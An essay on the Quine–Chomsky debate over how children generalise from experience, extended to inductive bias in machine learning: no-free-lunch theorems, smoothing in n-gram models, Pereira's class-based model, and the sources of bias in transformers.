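None of this would work for a child who found all stimulations equally alike. After a dozen rewards for saying "red" at red things, a thirteenth red thing would be no more likely than a blue one to elicit the word. Quine therefore credited children with a *quality space*, an ordering of stimulations by how similar the child treats them as being. He proposed to find out its layout by watching the child learn:

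1. Show the child something crimson and reward the response "red".
2. Show the child something yellow and discourage "red" until the response stops. Psychologists call this extinction.
3. Show the child something pink and something orange, and see which of them elicits "red".

If pink elicits the word and orange does not, Quine inferred that

d(crimson, pink) < d(crimson, orange)

where d is distance in the child's quality space. The inference is not quite watertight, since orange may fail to elicit "red" because it is close to the yellow in step 2, rather than because it is far from crimson. A careful tester would repeat the test with a different discouraged colour. The child's hesitation gives further clues, because a slower response suggests a greater distance.

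The tests can even reveal differences that the child does not notice. Suppose the child can tell A from C but can't tell either from B. Then B must differ from both, or the child would treat A and C alike. The tests rank distances without giving them units, but a ranking can still reveal something about the shape of the space. For instance, four stimuli that were all equally far apart could not lie on a line or a flat surface, so the space would need at least three dimensions.

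Each test also teaches the child something. The philosopher Donald Davidson, who read drafts of the book, warned that the tests might therefore create the spacing they seem to reveal. Quine proposed giving the tests to different children in different orders. If the same spacing emerged each time, the tests had probably not produced it. He pointed out that this check can only detect features that children share. The check relies on the assumption that nature is uniform, which is itself an inductive bias.

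The other difficulty is more serious for his theory. While a child is learning "ball", a red ball may turn out to be nearer to a green ball than to a red kerchief. While the same child is learning "red", the order may be reversed:

"Ball": d(red ball, green ball) < d(red ball, red kerchief)

"Red": d(red ball, red kerchief) < d(red ball, green ball)

No single measure of distance satisfies both. Quine concluded that even within one sense there may be several distances, each in a different "respect", and said he had no need to speculate further. But a learner with several distances has to select one before it can use similarity to generalise.

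### Similarity and Goodman's emeralds

In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", Quine used the same idea to answer Goodman's riddle. Suppose a child has seen only green emeralds before *t*, and after *t* sees one green stone and one blue one. The green stone is closer in the child's quality space to the emeralds it already knows, so the child expects the next emerald to be green. The date when a stone is examined doesn't affect the light that reaches the child's eyes. *Grue* groups green stones examined before *t* with blue stones examined after it, although the two are far apart in the child's quality space.

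Quine's essay, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, gives the example that if a response to a red circle is rewarded, a pink ellipse will elicit it more readily than a blue triangle will. In the same passage, Quine called the innate standard of similarity a "commonplace of behavioral psychology" and denied that it counts against empiricism.

In another passage from the essay, reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that natural selection is presumably why our innate sense of similarity fits the world, in so far as that fit has made our simple expectations reasonably successful. He adds that people revise and multiply their standards of similarity as they grow up, and that scientific theory eventually supplies standards very different from the ones we start with.

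Natural selection can explain why we have expected green so far, but it cannot show that we are right to expect it after *t*. All our ancestors lived before *t*, so a creature that sorted stones by grueness would have done exactly as well as they did. Quine did not regard this as a failure, because he did not think philosophy could justify science from outside. "Epistemology, for me, is only science self-applied," he wrote in his *Replies*. He was therefore answering the factual question about induction, which is the one that matters for language acquisition. His answer is promising but thin, because he says that children project the patterns that seem similar to them but not which patterns those are.

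### Was the quality space too narrow?

Chomsky suspected that Quine was thinking only of dimensions with "some simple physical correlate such as hue or brightness". Many concepts do not seem to work that way. Chomsky wrote that it is a question of fact whether *house* corresponds to a region in a space of physical dimensions or depends on what houses are for, and that the same goes for *knife*. An igloo and a tower block look nothing alike, though people live in both, and a doll's house looks more like a typical house than either of them does.

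Quine answered that his definition does not limit the dimensions. The space contains stimulations of every kind. Irrelevant features drop out during the tests, and the tester works out the dimensions last, from the completed ranking of distances. Quine also objected to Chomsky's remark that he had "postulated" a quality space. He replied that nothing could learn without one and that experiments can compare the distances in it. For *house*, he referred Chomsky to his notion of *stimulus meaning*, roughly the class of stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to a given sentence. A shape or a colour might unite the members of that class, but so might a function.

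Quine was right about the definition, and Chomsky had misread him. But Quine's answer about houses addresses a different question. A record of everything that prompts an adult to assent to "That's a house" would capture the finished concept however the adult acquired it. The quality space was supposed to explain how a child gets from a few houses to that concept, which requires the igloo to be near the other houses in the child's space, or to become near them. Quine's reply allows for this but doesn't explain how it happens.

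It is also unclear what similarity can explain if a child's responses are the only evidence for it. *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (2020) identifies this as the problem for anyone who wants to follow behaviourist rules and still explain a child's responses by what the child perceives as similar. If a tester places pink near crimson because the child called both "red", the tester can't then explain the child's use of "red" by saying that pink is near crimson. The explanation is no longer circular if an ordering measured with one word predicts how the child will extend another. Checking this would be a real test of the theory, but it is also where the trouble with "ball" and "red" is most serious, because the ordering that fits one word may be wrong for the next.

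### Do children learn sentences?

Chomsky next objected that someone learning a language develops principles that fix the form and meaning of indefinitely many sentences, rather than "learning sentences", a notion he found "almost unintelligible". He thought that describing this knowledge as a net of associations built by conditioning conflicted sharply with all the evidence.

He had offered a different picture nine years earlier. The child who learns a language, according to Chomsky, in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, has in some sense constructed its grammar from observations of sentences and nonsentences. He called this a remarkable type of theory construction, which children complete in an astonishingly short time and to a large extent independently of intelligence. (The nonsentences were to come from corrections by other speakers.)

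Quine was indignant because he had never held that a speaker's sentences are finite or that people generally learn them whole, and he thought Chomsky should have hesitated to attribute such an absurd view to him. *Word and Object* mentions the "infinite totality of sentences" in a speaker's language, and in a 1951 essay Quine described the grammarian's task as listing the smallest meaningful units and describing the constructions that combine them. By "learning sentences" he had meant learning some as wholes and producing others by analogical substitution, and he had said that even this was only a beginning.

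The texts support Quine here. His example of "My hand hurts" would make no sense if he had thought that children learn every sentence separately. But the texts do not settle whether conditioning can produce the knowledge that Chomsky was describing. Conditioning, as Quine uses it for "Mama", strengthens a response to a stimulus that was present when the reward came. Extending it to sentences that nobody has ever uttered requires specifying which features of the old sentences carry over to the new ones, and Quine uses only analogy to do this.

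### What counts as an analogy?

Chomsky objected that "analogical synthesis" is an empty phrase until someone specifies which analogies a speaker draws. Quine did not answer this directly. English questions are a good test of how much the objection matters, because a child who has heard only simple questions must rely on some similarity or analogy to form more complex ones.

From the statement "The man who is tall is happy", the main-clause rule produces "Is the man who is tall happy?" and the first-auxiliary rule produces "Is the man who tall is happy?" A simple way to measure the distance between two strings is to count the words that must be deleted or inserted to turn one into the other. Both questions are at distance 2 from the statement, because each moves one word, which takes a deletion and an insertion. Both are also at distance 3 from the familiar question "Is the man happy?", because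 each adds three words to it. So a child who relied on this measure of similarity would have no reason to prefer either question.

Another measure favours strings made of familiar pairs of neighbouring words. It does better here, since "who is" and "is tall" are common and "who tall" is not. But it favours the wrong question formed from "The boys who can swim are happy". The correct question, "Are the boys who can swim happy?", contains the unusual pair "swim happy". The incorrect one, "Can the boys who swim are happy?", consists entirely of pairs that occur in good English sentences, including "swim are", which occurs in "The boys who swim are happy".

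A measure that compares how sentences divide into nested groups would favour the main-clause rule both times. A similarity ordering over strings can therefore favour the right rule, the wrong rule or neither, depending on what it counts, and Quine's definition of a quality space permits all of these orderings. Similarly, a child shown a red ball may not know whether "red" refers to colour or shape, but soon hears the word in the presence of a red kerchief. A child who hears only simple questions gets no such evidence about whether position or grouping matters.

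Analogical substitution can seem more helpful because it sometimes produces the correct question. If "the man who is tall" can replace "the man" in statements, the child can make the same replacement in "Is the man happy?" and get "Is the man who is tall happy?" But the child could also start from another pair of sentences it has heard.

| Step | Statement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Start from this pair | The man is happy | Is the man happy? |
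| Insert "who is tall" after "man" | The man who is tall is happy | Is the man who is tall happy? |
| Start instead from this pair | The man is tall | Is the man tall? |
| Insert "who" after "man" and add "is happy" at the end | The man who is tall is happy | Is the man who tall is happy? (not English) |

Both analogies begin with an ordinary statement and its question, change the two in the same way and arrive at the same longer statement, but they produce different questions. The second is wrong because it treats "The man is tall" as still being a sentence inside the longer one, when those words are now part of the subject. Appealing to analogy doesn't explain how a child would know this, so Chomsky's complaint was justified.

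Two years later, in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) supplied part of what was missing. He credited every native speaker with "some recursive habit of mind, however unconscious", that produces sentences shaped like trees, with groups of words inside larger groups. He thought this was obvious because a speaker has infinitely many sentences available. He also discussed the philosopher Peter Geach's example, "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald". The words "Plato was bald" appear together in this sentence but don't form a grammatical unit. A child who treated them as a unit and replaced them with "it rained" would get "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was it rained".

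With a treelike habit, the child can reject the second analogy for the same reason. Quine wrote that speakers have "acquired" this habit, which suggests that he thought children learn it, perhaps from ordinary statements in which "he" can replace "the man who is tall". Someone who agrees with Chomsky will answer that a child must already be looking for groups of words like this to notice the replacements. The 1968 exchange doesn't settle this disagreement, but it does show that similarity and analogy can't replace an account of how the learner represents sentences.

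### Is the probability of a sentence a useless notion?

Quine defined a language as a complex of dispositions to verbal behaviour. Chomsky took this to mean a set of probabilities for utterances in definable circumstances, and objected that the "probability of a sentence" is "an entirely useless" notion. On empirical grounds, he wrote, the probability of his producing a given English sentence was indistinguishable from that of his producing a given Japanese one. He added that Quine avoided the problem by "shifting his ground" to a single arbitrary experiment, in which someone offers a speaker a sentence and notes whether the speaker assents or dissents.

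Quine replied that dispositions to assent and dissent are among a speaker's verbal dispositions, so he had not changed his position by choosing them. He chose them because listening alone does not distinguish words whose meanings overlap. Someone who sees a white rabbit might remark on the rabbit or on its colour, and an observer has to ask to find out which other stimulations the word would cover. Quine suggested that if Chomsky's point about English and Japanese does not affect this kind of experiment, then the experiment was judicious rather than arbitrary.

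Quine returned to the subject in 1970, comparing verbal dispositions to solubility and weight. Nobody defines solubility in water by the absolute probability that a thing will dissolve, whether or not it is in water, or weight by the absolute probability that a thing will fall, whether or not something is holding it up. Verbal dispositions would be equally idle, Quine wrote, if defined by the probability of an utterance "out of the blue". He was puzzled that Chomsky had mentioned "certain definable 'circumstances'" and then ignored them.

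This is Quine's strongest point. A lump of sugar that never touches water is still soluble, and a speaker who never says "The man who is tall is happy" may still be disposed to accept it. The comparison also shows how a finite person can have dispositions that concern infinitely many sentences, but it does not explain how the person acquired them. Chemists explained solubility by the structure of sugar and water, and Chomsky wanted a corresponding explanation for speech.

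Chomsky was right that we can't measure the probability of such a sentence by counting how often people say it. If each word of a ten-word English sentence has a probability of 1/100, given the words before it, the sentence has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. A person who uttered one sentence every five seconds for 80 years, without sleeping, would produce only about 500 million. The sentence's observed frequency would almost certainly be zero, as it would be for a sentence of Japanese.

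The probability can still be useful. We can estimate it from the parts, as in the calculation above, and a learner like Horning's only has to compare the probabilities that different grammars assign to what it has heard, however small they are. Language models routinely assign such probabilities to strings. Chomsky's "entirely" was therefore too strong, although neither he nor Quine was discussing probabilities of this kind in 1968, and Quine's defence of assent and dissent does not need them.

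### Is translation worse off than physics?

The exchange about translation concerned underdetermination itself. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter, using only the speakers' observable behaviour. A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist tentatively translates this as "Rabbit". The linguist can test the guess by asking speakers for assent or dissent on other occasions. But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are parts of a rabbit, so these tests cannot show whether the term *gavagai* applies to the whole animal or to each of its parts. English speakers settle this with articles, plurals and phrases such as "the same". The linguist first has to guess which foreign expressions serve the same purpose, and a change in one guess can be offset by changes in others. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything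 the speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

Chomsky thought the study of language was in the same position as any other science. Physicists' theories also go beyond their evidence, and physicists adopt one tentatively. He complained that for language we are "for some reason, not permitted to have a 'tentative theory'". He took it as obvious that different theories fit the data, and asked why this should "occasion any surprise or concern".

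Quine answered that he had anticipated this reading and had written a paragraph to prevent it, which Chomsky quoted almost in full. He granted that all possible observations are compatible with several theories of physics and with several translation manuals. But he claimed that where translation is indeterminate, no fact makes one manual right and its rivals wrong, even if we accept our present physics and know every truth about nature, including the unobservable ones. He called the indeterminacy of translation "parallel but additional" to the underdetermination of physics.

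Chomsky had indeed answered a weaker claim than the one Quine was making. Quine was partly to blame, because he also wrote in *Word and Object* that sensory evidence leaves our own theories underdetermined "to the same degree" that verbal dispositions leave translation underdetermined. The stronger claim needs a stronger argument, because the complete truth about nature would include the complete truth about the speakers' brains and how they learned their words. If those facts favoured one translation manual, translation would be no more indeterminate than physics. In his reply to Chomsky, Quine says that they would not favour one, but he does not show why. Dolan (1967) had already argued that the indeterminacy doctrine does not follow from the analysis Quine gave in support of it.

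Whether Quine or Chomsky was right makes little difference to the problem of how children learn to form questions. A child who adopts the first-auxiliary rule will at some point say or accept different sentences from a child who adopts the main-clause rule, so their later behaviour reveals which rule each chose. But the sentences a child has already heard don't determine the choice, and this ordinary underdetermination, as Chomsky understood it, is enough to raise the question of how children choose.

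### Innate structure and the evidence for it

Quine and Chomsky agreed that the learner contributes something to learning, though this is the point on which people most often think they disagreed. Quine said that there could be no induction, habit or conditioning unless the subject was already disposed to treat one stimulation as more similar to a second than to a third. He also welcomed any innate mechanisms of language aptitude, "however elaborate", that Chomsky could make intelligible and plausible. Chomsky (1959) had pointed out in his review of Skinner that everyone recognises some contribution by the organism. He thought people disagreed about its character and complexity, and about what kinds of research would specify it.

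That also describes his disagreement with Quine well. The quality space gives the child very little to start with. Quine introduced it with colours and faces, and although he allowed it to contain much more, he never said what else a child would need in it to learn a grammar. Chomsky thought that the grammar was so complex and abstract, and learned so fast, that the child must start with something much more specific. Because Quine was open to elaborate mechanisms, he could accept such a discovery without giving up anything he had said, but for the same reason his theory gave no grounds to expect it.

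They differed more sharply over evidence. Quine wanted every claim about a speaker's grammar to be connected with dispositions to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances. He was therefore suspicious when linguists preferred one set of unconscious rules to another that generates the same sentences, since a rule may fit a speaker's behaviour without guiding it. His colour-blind man is an example, since we could not tell from his outward agreement about what is red how he achieved it. But Quine suggested that two such sets of rules might go with different dispositions to accept certain transformations or inferences, and he asked linguists to be explicit about their criteria.

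Quine had similar doubts about linguistic universals, the features common to all languages, which often serve as evidence for innate structure. Suppose someone reports that every language they have examined has subjects and predicates. Quine observed that they have translated all these languages into English, so they can always point to whatever corresponds to an English subject. Without a behavioural test, he saw no way to tell whether they had found the construction in those languages or imposed it through translation. The objection is weaker against claims about which strings speakers accept, because researchers can ask the speakers without translating anything.

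Asking speakers about a sentence doesn't always show whether it is grammatical. They find both "Is the man who tall is happy?" and "This stone is thinking about Vienna" bizarre, but grammarians have traditionally counted sentences like the second as grammatical. Chomsky thought speakers have a complete and precise sense of what is grammatical, which the linguist has to uncover. Quine thought speakers' reactions settle only some cases, and that grammarians decide the rest by choosing the simplest system of rules that covers the clear ones.

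Quine held that experiments can to some degree separate the innate features of a quality space from the acquired ones. He cited work by behavioural psychologists from 1923 to 1937 on such questions as how far a response to one tone spreads to other tones. Neither he nor Chomsky had comparable experiments on sentence structure. Crain and Nakayama came closer in 1987, when they tested a rule about structure by having children ask a doll questions. But their youngest subjects were three years old and had probably already heard about ten million words, so the children's success cannot show how much of the rule was innate.

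## Can any learner generalise without a bias?

According to Quine, a child learns nothing from a reward unless it already treats some stimulations as more alike than others. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that every learner, whatever it is learning, needs something similar, which he called a bias. His argument uses very little mathematics and applies to language models as well as children, but people often draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

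### Why fitting the data is not enough

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-no features: whether it is hot, whether it is brightly coloured and whether it reeks. That makes 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A complete hypothesis labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible hypotheses.

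Suppose the person has tried six of the eight kinds and disliked them all. Each bowl halves the number of labellings that still fit, so six bowls reduce it from 256 to 4. The two untried kinds are both hot and bright, and the four remaining labellings label them as follows.

| Remaining labelling | Hot, bright, does not reek | Hot, bright, reeks |
|---|---|---|
| Never tasty | Not tasty | Not tasty |
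| Tasty if hot, bright and reeking | Not tasty | Tasty |
| Tasty if hot, bright and not reeking | Tasty | Not tasty |
| Tasty if hot and bright | Tasty | Tasty |

For each untried kind, two of the remaining labellings predict a tasty bowl and two predict a bad one. A learner that starts with all 256 labellings, discards the refuted ones and trusts the rest equally therefore has no basis for predicting either. More data of the same sort would not help. Every labelling that fits the data and marks an unseen case as tasty has a counterpart that fits equally well and differs only on that case. The surviving labellings therefore split evenly on every unseen case, however many cases there are. This learner can repeat what it has observed but can't generalise from it. It could toss a coin for each untried bowl, but the results would have nothing to do with the six bowls it had tried.

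To predict anything from the data, the learner has to treat the four survivors unequally. One way to do this is with a restriction bias, a hard limit on the hypothesis class. Suppose the learner can only consider labellings that depend on at most one feature. There are eight of these: always tasty, never tasty, and two for each feature. The six bad bowls rule out all of them except "never tasty", so the learner predicts that the other two kinds will be bad too.

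The other way is a preference bias, which ranks the hypotheses in the class without ruling any out. Suppose a second learner can consider all 256 labellings but tries those that depend on fewer features first. After six bad bowls, it also predicts that the rest will be bad. Now both learners taste a hot, bright bowl that does not reek, and it is tasty. The first learner has no hypotheses left. The second tries "tasty if hot and bright", which depends on two features, before "tasty if hot, bright and not reeking", which depends on three. It therefore predicts that the last kind of bowl, which is hot, bright and reeking, will be tasty too.

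The two learners agreed about everything until the seventh bowl. A small amount of data may not reveal whether a learner's bias is a restriction or a preference. To find out, one has to see what the learner does when the data go against the bias.

### Are some biases better than others?

Mitchell's argument is about whether a learner can make predictions at all. David Wolpert argued that, in one precise sense, no way of making them is better than any other before any facts about the world are considered. In the oatmeal example, every learner must label the two untried kinds in one of four ways. Whichever it chooses, it makes no errors if one of the surviving labellings is true, one error if either of two others is true, and two errors if the last is true. Every learner's error rate, averaged over the four labellings, is therefore one half.

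The result for yes-no labels in general is that, for every learner A and every training set that leaves some cases out,

average over all targets *f* of (error rate of A on the unseen cases) = 1/2

Here a target is a possible true labelling. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) extends the result to targets in which the same case can have different labels on different occasions. Results of this kind are known as *no-free-lunch theorems*. Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data and picking the method that predicts it best. One odd consequence of the theorems is that anti-cross-validation, which picks the method that predicts the held-back data worst, does equally well on Wolpert's average over targets.

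The theorem depends on counting only unseen cases and treating every error as equally bad. Wolpert points out that learners do differ under other measures, such as squared error. A definite guess then has an error of 0 or 1, which averages one half. A learner that never generalises, and answers "50 per cent" to everything, has the lowest average error because its error is always one quarter.

That is a reason to be suspicious of the average itself, which gives every target the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has justified this weighting and that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all 256 labellings are equally probable, the label of each bowl is independent of all the others, as if someone had tossed a coin for each. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) uses coin tosses to illustrate the kind of target included in the average. No learner can predict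 a fair coin, so none does better than the rest.

Goldblum and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, and a bound they use shows how strange the assumption is. If all strings of *n* yes-no labels are equally probable, the chance that some computer program at least *k* bits shorter than the string can produce it is at most 2^(1−k). For 1,000 labels, the chance that a program of 900 bits or fewer could produce them is at most 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Almost all the targets in a uniform average therefore have little or no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues hold that the problems people care about share much structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit it well.

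Equal weights are hard to defend as the neutral choice for someone who knows nothing, because what counts as equal depends on what one is counting. Suppose that instead of giving each labelling the same probability, we give the same probability to each possible *number* of tasty kinds, from zero to eight, and then divide it evenly among the labellings with that number. This looks just as neutral. After six bad bowls, the probability that the next kind is also bad is then 7/8, whereas with equal weights on labellings it stays at 1/2 whatever the learner has seen.

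Wolpert has two answers, of which the second is better. The first is that as many priors over targets favour learner A as favour learner B, so replacing the uniform prior with another doesn't by itself give a reason to prefer either learner. This seems weak to critics of the uniform average, because saying "as many" of infinitely many priors weights them all equally again.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that the theorems matter most when the distribution over problems is not uniform. They show that anyone who prefers cross-validation to its opposite relies on an assumption about which problems the world contains. He says nobody has ever stated this assumption formally. He made the same point about neural networks earlier, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, arguing that anyone who fits a network to data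 and trusts it on new cases is assuming something about the physical universe.

Goldblum and colleagues agree that a bias helps only if it suits the problem, but claim that the biases of networks often do. There is reason to expect children's biases to suit the language they are learning, because they hear it from people who also learned it as children, presumably with much the same biases. A language that such learners tended to get wrong would have changed as they passed it on, so the languages children have to learn are not a random sample of all possible sets of strings.

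Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to treating every learning method as a function from data alone to conclusions. Many methods also take a model, or hypothesis class, that the user chooses, and one can show that they do well relative to that model. Horning's learner is one such method, since it has to be given a list of grammars and a prior. This is a good defence of statisticians, who can choose a model to suit the problem. It is less help with children, because nobody gives a child a list of grammars. A child's model has to be innate or come from earlier learning.

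None of these objections weakens Mitchell's argument. The critics want to replace the uniform average with one that gives more weight to targets with a pattern, and a learner that relies on such a weighting has a bias.

### What follows a context that never occurred?

A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next, given the words before it, which are its context. Training usually adjusts the model to raise the probability of the training text, which is the product

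P(w₁ | c₁) × P(w₂ | c₂) × … × P(w_N | c_N)

with one factor for each word w in the text and its context c. A context that never occurs in the text contributes no factor. Two models that agree on every context in the text and disagree on all the others therefore fit it equally well. Contexts of the second kind are extremely common. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ sequences of five words, and a text of ten trillion words can contain at most one in ten million of them. Most of the rest are nonsense, but a speaker can easily produce a sensible one that is new. Something besides fit has to determine what the model predicts there.

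The simplest models look back only one word, and even they run into the difficulty. Take an invented text of 1,000 words, 90 of them different, in which "old" occurs ten times. "Man" follows it six times, "dog" three times and "house" once. Neither "old teacher" nor "old of" ever occurs. If the model's probabilities are just the observed frequencies, both pairs get zero, and so does every sentence containing either of them. *Smoothing* methods avoid this by moving some probability to pairs that the text lacks. Three such methods are:

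1. Add one to the count of every possible pair. "Old teacher" then gets (0 + 1)/(10 + 90) = 0.01.
2. Take 90 per cent of the observed frequency and add 10 per cent of the word's frequency in the whole text. Suppose "of" and "man" each occur 50 times in the text and "teacher" 10 times.
3. Sort words into classes, and multiply the probability that a class follows "old" by the word's share of that class. Suppose "man", "dog", "house" and "teacher" belong to a class that accounts for 250 words of the text, and that "of" does not.

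| Method | "old man" | "old teacher" | "old of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mix in overall frequency | 0.545 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Word classes | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |

Neither "old teacher" nor "old of" occurs in the text, so the learner has no direct evidence about either. Adding one to every count leaves them tied, mixing in overall word frequency wrongly favours "old of", and using word classes correctly favours "old teacher". The classes may come from the text, if the learner groups words that occur in similar places, but the learner then has to assume that words which have shared some neighbours will share others. This assumption makes the text's evidence about "man" relevant to "teacher".

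The difference matters for a well-known argument in linguistics. In 1957 Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are meaningless, but only the first is grammatical. Chomsky assumed that no part of either had ever occurred in English, and concluded that any statistical model would treat them as equally remote from English.

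Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that this conclusion depends on an unstated assumption, that a statistical model must give zero probability to whatever it has not observed. That is true of raw frequencies but not of smoothed models, and one smoothing method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, was already in print by 1953. To test Chomsky's example, Pereira used a model that predicts each word y from the previous word x by way of a class c:

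P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(y | c)

The model had 16 classes, and a word could belong partly to several of them. An algorithm chose the probabilities to fit a body of newspaper text, and nobody specified which words belonged to which class. The resulting model assigned Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

The small number of classes made this possible. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of all word pairs has 100 million entries, and the model could fill each one separately. With 16 classes, it has about 320,000 numbers to set, so words have to share them. "Green" can lead the model to expect a plural noun even if it never preceded "ideas" in the newspapers.

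Pereira's result refutes Chomsky's claim about *any* statistical model, but it doesn't show that a two-word model captures English grammar. The incorrect question "Can the boys who swim are happy?" consists entirely of word pairs that occur in good sentences, so a two-word model has little basis for rejecting it. A sentence's probability also doesn't usually show whether it is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) mention in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is 64 times as probable because its words are more common. Chomsky's pair is a fairer test because both strings contain the same five words.

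### Where a transformer's bias can come from

Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that virtually all modern language models use a type of neural network called a transformer. Most of these models learn by predicting the next word. A transformer's bias can come from several parts of its design and training, rather than from a single component like the 16 classes in Pereira's model.

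- The tokeniser cuts text into the units that the network processes. If it cuts "unhappily" into "un", "happi" and "ly", the network can apply what it has learned from other words with those parts. If it keeps the word whole, the network has to learn about it from its own occurrences.
- The architecture determines how information from different words can combine. A transformer uses the same weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) at every position, so what it learns about a word early in a text can carry over to the same word later on. It also represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar lists tend to get similar treatment, much as words in the same class do in Pereira's model.
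- The initial weights are the numbers the network has before training, which engineers normally set at random.
- The objective is the quantity that training tries to improve. Predicting every next word gives a network reasons to pick up regularities that it could ignore if it only had to turn statements into questions.
- The optimiser is the procedure that changes the weights. It usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a small change in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

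A network with only two weights shows how the optimiser and the starting point can together determine which solution is learned when several fit the data. Suppose two features always occur together in the training data, the network adds their weights w₁ and w₂, and the correct output is always 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because they contribute equally to the error. If both start at 0, they end at 1 and 1. If they start at 3 and 0, they end at 2.5 and −0.5. For a new case with only the first feature, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.5, although they had the same data, architecture, objective and optimiser.

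In a large network these influences interact, and engineers can't simply infer the combined bias from the design. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) warn in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that "Ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias", and cite an experiment in which different architectures generalised differently from the same small, ambiguous dataset.

### Networks that can memorise anything

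Kodner and colleagues were responding to Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that language models succeed even though their architecture is relatively unconstrained. A well-known experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues appears to support him. They trained standard image-recognition networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks still learned the labels. A network that can fit any labelling may seem to have no bias.

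The experiment shows that such networks have hardly any *restriction* bias on their training data, which strengthens the case for a preference bias. Suppose a network is large enough to memorise arbitrary labels for its training and test photographs together. Then some settings of its weights get every training label right and every test label wrong, while others get both right. All of these settings fit the training data perfectly, yet when the training labels are correct, training reliably finds settings that do well on new photographs. Neither the data nor the limits of the hypothesis class can explain this, so something else must favour those settings.

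For a long time, the standard advice was to keep the hypothesis class small, because a very flexible model would memorise its data and predict badly. Futrell and Mahowald describe why researchers now doubt this. As a model grows, its error on new data typically falls and then rises, as the old theory predicts. But if it keeps growing past the point where it can memorise all the training data, the error often falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. Futrell and Mahowald say the mistake was to confuse how many hypotheses a model can express with how strongly it prefers some of them. They draw on a 2025 paper by Andrew Gordon Wilson, which recommends a flexible hypothesis class with a soft preference for simple hypotheses. Under a soft preference, a complex hypothesis needs more evidence but remains available if it is right, whereas a hard restriction can exclude it.

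The mathematics of how a preference can do the work of a restriction is older than these networks. Pereira had already pointed to results of this kind by David McAllester. In a simple version, the learner gives each hypothesis h a prior P(h) before it sees any data, and then receives n cases drawn independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

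The size of the hypothesis class doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose there are 10,000 training cases and δ is 1 per cent. If a hypothesis with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ fits them all, its error on new cases is at most about 6 per cent. Now suppose the labels are random. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the cases yes or no, so a hypothesis that memorises a typical labelling can't have a prior much above 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The bound on its error is then about 59 per cent, which is useless because guessing would give an error of 50 per cent. So even if a learner can memorise noise, we can still expect it to generalise well when a hypothesis to which it gave a relatively high prior before seeing the data fits the training cases.

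This doesn't contradict Wolpert. The formula covers errors on all new cases from the source, including repeats of training cases, while Wolpert counts only errors on unseen cases. The formula also doesn't guarantee that any hypothesis with a high prior will fit, and almost none would if every target were equally probable.

### Is the claim trivial?

In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski question whether soft and hard biases really differ. They argue that Wilson's soft preferences conceal hard assumptions, including a fixed class of computable hypotheses, a fixed prior tied to the architecture, and data drawn independently from one source. They also argue that the biases Futrell and Mahowald call domain-general are just domain-specific biases "of a different sort".

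Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that using "hard constraint" and "domain-specific" this way makes the terms trivial. Every network's hypothesis class excludes uncomputable hypotheses, so in that sense every learner has a hard constraint. Researchers were surprised that how large networks generalise depends less on the limits of the hypothesis class than on preferences among the hypotheses within it. Similarly, if depending on an architecture makes a bias domain-specific, then every bias is domain-specific. In the usual sense of the term, a network is a domain-general learner because its biases don't limit it to learning language.

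Futrell and Mahowald are right about the terminology, and their distinction between a hard restriction and a soft preference has testable consequences. If a community's language really did form questions by moving the first auxiliary, children with a hard restriction against rules based on word order could never learn it, while children with a soft preference against such rules would learn it but need more examples. Futrell and Mahowald mention a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. That is some evidence against a hard restriction, though people may have solved the impossible rules like a puzzle, without using whatever children use to acquire a language.

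Heinz and Rawski are more convincing when they say that a preference for simple hypotheses presupposes a way of measuring simplicity. Which hypothesis is simpler depends on the terms the learner starts with, as with *grue* and *green*. They also insist, following Wolpert, that a bias justifies a prediction only if it matches the problems the learner will face. So even if we know that a network prefers simple hypotheses, we still need to know whether English is simple in the relevant way.

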